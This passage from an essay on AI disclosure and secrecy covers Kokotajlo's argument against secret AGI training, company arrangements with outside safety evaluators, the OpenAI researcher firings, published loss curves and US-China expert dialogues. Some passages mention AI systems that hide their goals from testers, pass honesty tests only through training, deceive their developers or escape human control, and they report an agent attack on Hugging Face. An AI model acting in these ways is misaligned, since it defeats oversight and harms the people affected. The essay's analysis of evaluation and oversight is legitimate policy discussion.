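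The case against letting only people who know a secret vote on whether to reveal it is that they may also share an interest in keeping it. The Progressive's staff argued that secrecy about the hydrogen bomb let a security elite set nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny. Bostrom and colleagues saw the same difficulty in the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971. Most of the other officials with access would presumably have voted against the leak, so under this rule Ellsberg should have stayed silent, even though many of the citizens the government had misled would have voted for it.

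These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of information. The public can judge a policy on dangerous viruses without knowing a method for spreading HIV, but voters needed the facts in the Pentagon Papers to judge the war. The Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI, a set of ethical principles, allows for both cases. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone, 2019) contrasts its principle that AI research should remain open to all with its principle that people should restrict access when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety. The researcher's two techniques might meet the conditions for restricting access. It would be much harder to justify withholding her date or the date that the speakers of 2018 had in mind.

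Somebody also has to write the rules for what stays private. When Kosoy asked what they should be, one commenter thought it would be unwise for safety researchers to decide without the wider AI research community, whose work the rules would affect. Kosoy answered that she wanted rules for her own research, and that the wider community was the very group she wanted to keep things from. That is a fair reason to withhold a technique from them, but not to exclude them from a debate about which kinds of results to withhold. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) says that disclosure policies need a legitimate way to set norms, and *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* says that any move away from openness should be transparent. Kosoy met part of that standard by asking her question on a public forum, whereas the 2018 speakers kept even their reasons for secrecy confidential.

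## When companies and governments hold the information

Suppose an AI company employed the researcher with the two techniques. If she told only her colleagues, the company would combine the techniques and profit before its rivals could. Because withholding an idea protects a company's sales, outsiders have more reason to doubt a company that says it is keeping quiet for safety than a forum user who says the same and gives up credit for the idea.

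Besides its forecasts, a company may have reason to hide what its unreleased systems can do and how often they have misbehaved. Much of this information matters to both its profits and the public's safety. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, describes this overlap as a source of disputes between AI companies and their outside evaluators at a time when the companies were seeking trillion-dollar valuations.

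### Kokotajlo's case against training AGI in secret

In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI the year before, argued for requiring much of this information to be made public. His essay for the AI Futures Project, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, had been in his private drafts for a year. He guessed that companies usually told the public about an important new capability about three to nine months after they first had it.

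He expected that gap to grow once a company had AGI, which he defined as AI at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive job. The company's leaders would fear that the public would react badly, that rivals would speed up, or that somebody would shut the project down. The secret would also be easier to keep, because AI would be doing more of the research and fewer employees would need to know. Even if the gap stays the same length, it hides more progress as development gets faster. If a company works twice as fast as it did a year ago, as METR concluded about Anthropic, a six-month gap now hides as much progress as a one-year gap did then.

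A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the most powerful AI in the world was safe. Kokotajlo thought they would tell the White House, partly to protect themselves. A president who learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it, but one who already knew would see the whistleblower as a traitor. Officials would hesitate to consult many outside experts, since any of them might leak the secret.

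Kokotajlo thought this group would probably make a serious mistake without noticing. Users soon discover when an AI gives wrong answers, but an AI with its own goals has a reason to hide those goals from its testers. He expected a hurried project to produce at least a few failures of that kind, and thought a single one could be catastrophic. Even if the AI turned out to be safe, the small group controlling it could use it to take over the government. He worried about well-meaning people too. For example, they might fear being tried for their earlier recklessness and ask the AI how to avoid a trial.

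Kokotajlo once thought openness was harmful because it would intensify the race, but he changed his mind when he concluded that companies were already racing about as hard as they could. He now wanted chief executives to promise publicly that they would not train AGI in secret. Once their systems reached agreed scores on standard tests, companies would post the results of their best internal models and let at least 10,000 outside researchers use those models under close monitoring, while keeping the weights secret. They would also publish a "safety case", their argument that a system does not endanger the public, and let employees criticise it without asking permission.

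He estimated that these measures would put between 10 and 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking whether the AI was safe. The same few people would still make the decisions, but they would hear from a much wider range of critics. He said he was not confident in the argument and even less confident in the particular policies.

### Ten thousand testers and one Stalin

Security is the obvious objection. By the calculation Conjecture used for its own staff, if each of 10,000 researchers has a 99.99% chance of behaving honestly, the chance that they all do is 37%. Monitoring would catch some of the dishonest ones, and none of them could copy the weights. But one who wasn't caught could use an unreleased model to find software flaws before anyone had a defence, or collect its answers so a rival could train a cheaper model on them.

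Public test results would also show rivals how close they were. In the formal models of races, this is dangerous if a small lead would decide the outcome. Kokotajlo replied that China's government would find out by spying anyway. He compared this to the Manhattan Project, which its leaders hid from Congress but not from Stalin.

That comparison supports Kokotajlo's reply less than it seems to. Stalin's spies told him about the bomb years before Hiroshima, but he began a crash programme only after the bombing, when everyone knew the weapon worked. A government may respond much more strongly to a public demonstration than to a spy's report that it only half believes. Kokotajlo's reply also doesn't cover criminals or smaller companies, which have no intelligence service.

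A company that followed his rules alone would tell its rivals a great deal and learn nothing in return, so the rules would probably work better as regulation, which he also recommended, than as voluntary promises. Some of his proposals would give away much less information than others. A safety case can reveal little about how to build a model, and employees can criticise the safety case in public without revealing anything their employer hasn't already published. These two measures are easier to defend than a public scoreboard or access for thousands of people.

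### What evaluators may publish

In 2026 the leading companies chose a more limited kind of openness, letting a few outside evaluators see confidential material and publish their conclusions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. These evaluators are a larger and better-equipped version of the trusted intermediary Jessica Taylor had suggested.

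The companies and the evaluators disagreed about who would control the reports. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work. Anthropic said the sources' account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve whole reports.

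Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had laptops, desks and internal access much like those of its own risk assessors. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can make them remove information in narrow categories it defined beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

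Only METR has these terms, and Anthropic's other evaluators get less. Those on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic also pays the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

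OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The best documented is with Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out its terms, which differ from METR's at Anthropic in several ways:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What is off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | The internal messaging system, among other things |
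| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | OpenAI approves staff in advance and must be told before serious talks with anyone else |
| What the company may redact | Narrow categories defined beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion |
| What the evaluator may say about redactions | Whether they were justified | How they affect the conclusions |

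Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI can't demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, though it may ask evaluators to delay publication.

The other three agreements are narrower. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that the company uses only internally. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but noted that none covers whether OpenAI follows its safety policies.

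In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that someone who could speak only to approved colleagues and couldn't read internal messages would hardly count as an employee. OpenAI replied in the same story that no standards for such evaluations existed yet, that evaluators could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026).

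Outside researchers need time as much as they need access. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent six days in total at the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the researchers themselves acknowledged this limitation of their analysis.

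Good access doesn't guarantee that readers will see the evidence either. METR reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, a much broader right than the one it described in October. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers could see how much was missing, but they couldn't work through the reasoning themselves. This mattered because METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

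Ajeya Cotra, who had moved to METR but was writing for herself, thought the whole approach relied too heavily on private judgement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argued that talk of "auditing" AI companies was premature. An accountant checks a company's books against settled rules, but nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI might try to escape human control. A model may do well on an honesty test only because it learned in training to pass such tests. Without an agreed standard, an evaluator's verdict is an expert opinion, and other experts need to see the evidence to judge it.

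### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, while the companies were negotiating these terms, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press. Korbak said talking to METR was part of the job and reported being told that the problem was the way it was done.

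In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Outsiders can't settle this, because the details of what the researchers shared are confidential.

Nobody has published evidence of how other employees reacted, so the chilling effect is plausible but not established. Even if OpenAI's account is right, employees who don't know exactly which messages broke the rules may decide it is safest to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce that risk by publishing the rule it says the three broke, with examples of what staff may share.

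Mowshowitz reports that all three had worked closely on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack and later saw the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni recalled watching evaluators negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?"

AI companies have silenced former employees more directly. Until 2024 OpenAI asked people who left to sign agreements not to criticise it and told them they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. Kokotajlo refused. If he had signed, his essay might never have appeared. OpenAI dropped the condition after journalists reported it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that his company had never tied such promises to employees' shares, but that it had routinely put them in severance agreements and had come to think this was wrong.

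### Publishing the numbers

Companies have also begun to publish figures that they used to guard. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released several years of measurements of how well its models predict text after pretraining. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports "log-perplexity" (also called loss), which falls as a model gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model that scored about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean probability given to the correct next token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to about 47% for that model.

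Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits based partly on this number, and not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models better. He expected further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He admitted that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which rivals don't have, so rivals can tell how fast OpenAI is improving more easily than how far ahead it is.

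Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for the disclosure and added that it was "More than Anthropic did!", according to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Anthropic had published other figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released Anthropic's loss curve too. Kaplan (2026) said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that he was responding in kind, which suggests that one company's openness can lead another to disclose more.

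Kaplan went further by discussing training compute, the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model. He wrote that better methods had contributed most to recent growth in capabilities, and that outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used. Most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world at the time, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

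This strategic information has obvious public value. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If Kaplan counted operations as the law does, some of the most capable models of 2026 fell below the threshold, and legislators need to know that. But the disclosure may also encourage competitors. A newcomer that had expected to need 4 × 10²⁶ operations to match Claude would learn that 0.8 × 10²⁶ was enough, a fifth of what it had planned for. It would still have to find methods as good as Anthropic's, which Kaplan didn't describe.

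Kaplan and Pachocki both roughly followed Krakovna's rule of sharing strategy and keeping techniques private. This worked better for them than it would for the researcher with the two techniques, because a measurement of past progress is useful even if readers don't know how the progress was made, whereas her forecast is hard to believe without her reasons. But the loss figures miss important progress. Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although later stages of training made its models far more capable. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make dangerous progress.

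### A weakness announced without its details

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptographic methods that protect the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their techniques, but said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

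This is staged disclosure, which security researchers already practise when they give a software company time to fix a flaw. A mathematical weakness is harder to deal with because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. The US government had planned to finish moving to "post-quantum" standards, which rest on different mathematics, by about 2035. Anthropic and OpenAI said the weaknesses don't affect those standards, and both now plan to adopt them in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had intended.

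The companies could hardly have got the algorithms replaced while keeping quiet, because millions of organisations would have to spend money on the change and needed a reason. Three days before the announcement, the National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move. Anyone watching closely might have wondered what the agency knew, just as Georgy Flyorov had wondered why papers on fission had stopped appearing.

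In an earlier case, a company and a government repaired a weakness without explaining it. In the 1970s IBM designed an encryption standard for the US government and discovered a powerful new way to attack such ciphers. It strengthened the design against the attack but agreed with the National Security Agency to keep the method secret, because it would have worked against many other ciphers. Outsiders saw unexplained choices in the design and suspected that the agency had built in a secret weakness. Two academics published the same attack in about 1990, and an IBM designer confirmed the story in 1994. Secrecy had protected the method for more than 15 years, but it had also led to years of suspicion about a change that made the cipher stronger.

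Bitcoin's price fell sharply immediately after the 2026 announcement, and people tried to work out which algorithms were involved. The Financial Times reported that the findings don't break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. Reports like this reassure banks, but they also narrow the search for anyone looking for the weakness. Bitcoin uses different mathematics, called elliptic curves, so the news about RSA gave its owners little reassurance.

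Every other developer also learned from the announcement that a sufficiently capable AI can find such weaknesses. Two companies had already done this separately, which suggests that a third may soon do the same. The companies probably had to accept this risk, but it means that withholding the methods can only delay other developers.

Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, The Record reported. The public therefore had more evidence than the companies' word. But the agencies that learned of the weaknesses first have mixed interests. The National Security Agency protects American networks but also reads foreign communications, so it might gain from a weakness that other countries haven't repaired. Governments that the Americans didn't brief had to rely on the public statement.

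### What rivals may say to each other

If Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to agree privately on how fast to develop AI, American competition law would be an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. A company can legally slow down on its own, but if rivals agree to slow down, customers may lose the better products that competition would have brought them.

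Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, claiming that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between the companies. According to the Associated Press, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver so that companies could talk about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. The subscribers will have to show that the companies actually agreed, because the law doesn't forbid executives from holding the same opinion.

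Good intentions may not be enough of a defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule against its members competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected this, holding that a defendant can't justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful. An AI company that defended a private pact by saying that competition makes AI dangerous would be arguing something similar, though a court might treat a shared safety standard more leniently.

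Antitrust law therefore gives companies a reason to hold some discussions in public. Pachocki and Kaplan published their figures for everyone, including customers, and Kaplan described the proposed limits as ones that companies could adopt individually. If they had exchanged the same curves in a private meeting, a court would have had more reason to be suspicious. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed this kind of guidance.

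Companies have more freedom to talk privately to governments, because the law protects people who lobby together for new rules. In 2026, Anthropic showed a draft AI safety bill to a few congressional offices, and someone leaked a version to the press. Critics objected that it would override too many state laws. Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would change the draft to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic had publicly advocated the bill's main ideas for months, but outsiders could find faults in the wording only after the leak.

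### Closed dialogues between American and Chinese experts

Governments that distrust each other sometimes let private experts talk first. Diplomats call this "track two", and the experts can discuss proposals without committing anyone to them. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have held a dialogue on AI and national security. Its participants have included retired generals and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. They have published essays on military AI and a glossary of terms. The glossary is useful because officials can't agree to limit something they define differently.

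In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met privately with Chinese experts in Geneva twice in 2023. The governments knew about the meetings, but the public did not until then.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin from China. The scientists meet in private and then publish a statement. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed "red lines", including a ban on AI copying or improving itself without explicit human approval. In Venice that September, they called for countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies. In Shanghai in July 2025, with Geoffrey Hinton among them, they warned that AI systems were already showing signs of deceiving their developers and asked for red lines that outsiders could verify.

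These statements show that prominent scientists in both countries can agree on what to fear, which weakens the claim that China's experts don't care about the danger. It is much harder to show that the statements changed what either government did. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Participants in the track-two dialogues had discussed such ideas for years, but the United States had already made the same commitment for its own weapons in 2022, so the dialogues may have contributed little.

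During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists met privately at the Pugwash conferences, where the Americans argued that defences against missiles would only lead each side to build more missiles. The Soviet premier dismissed that argument when the Americans put it to him in 1967, but the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences in 1972. Historians who credit the scientists could draw on interviews and archives that became available decades later. In the talks on AI, most of the people who know whether a private conversation changed an official's mind have promised not to repeat what they heard.
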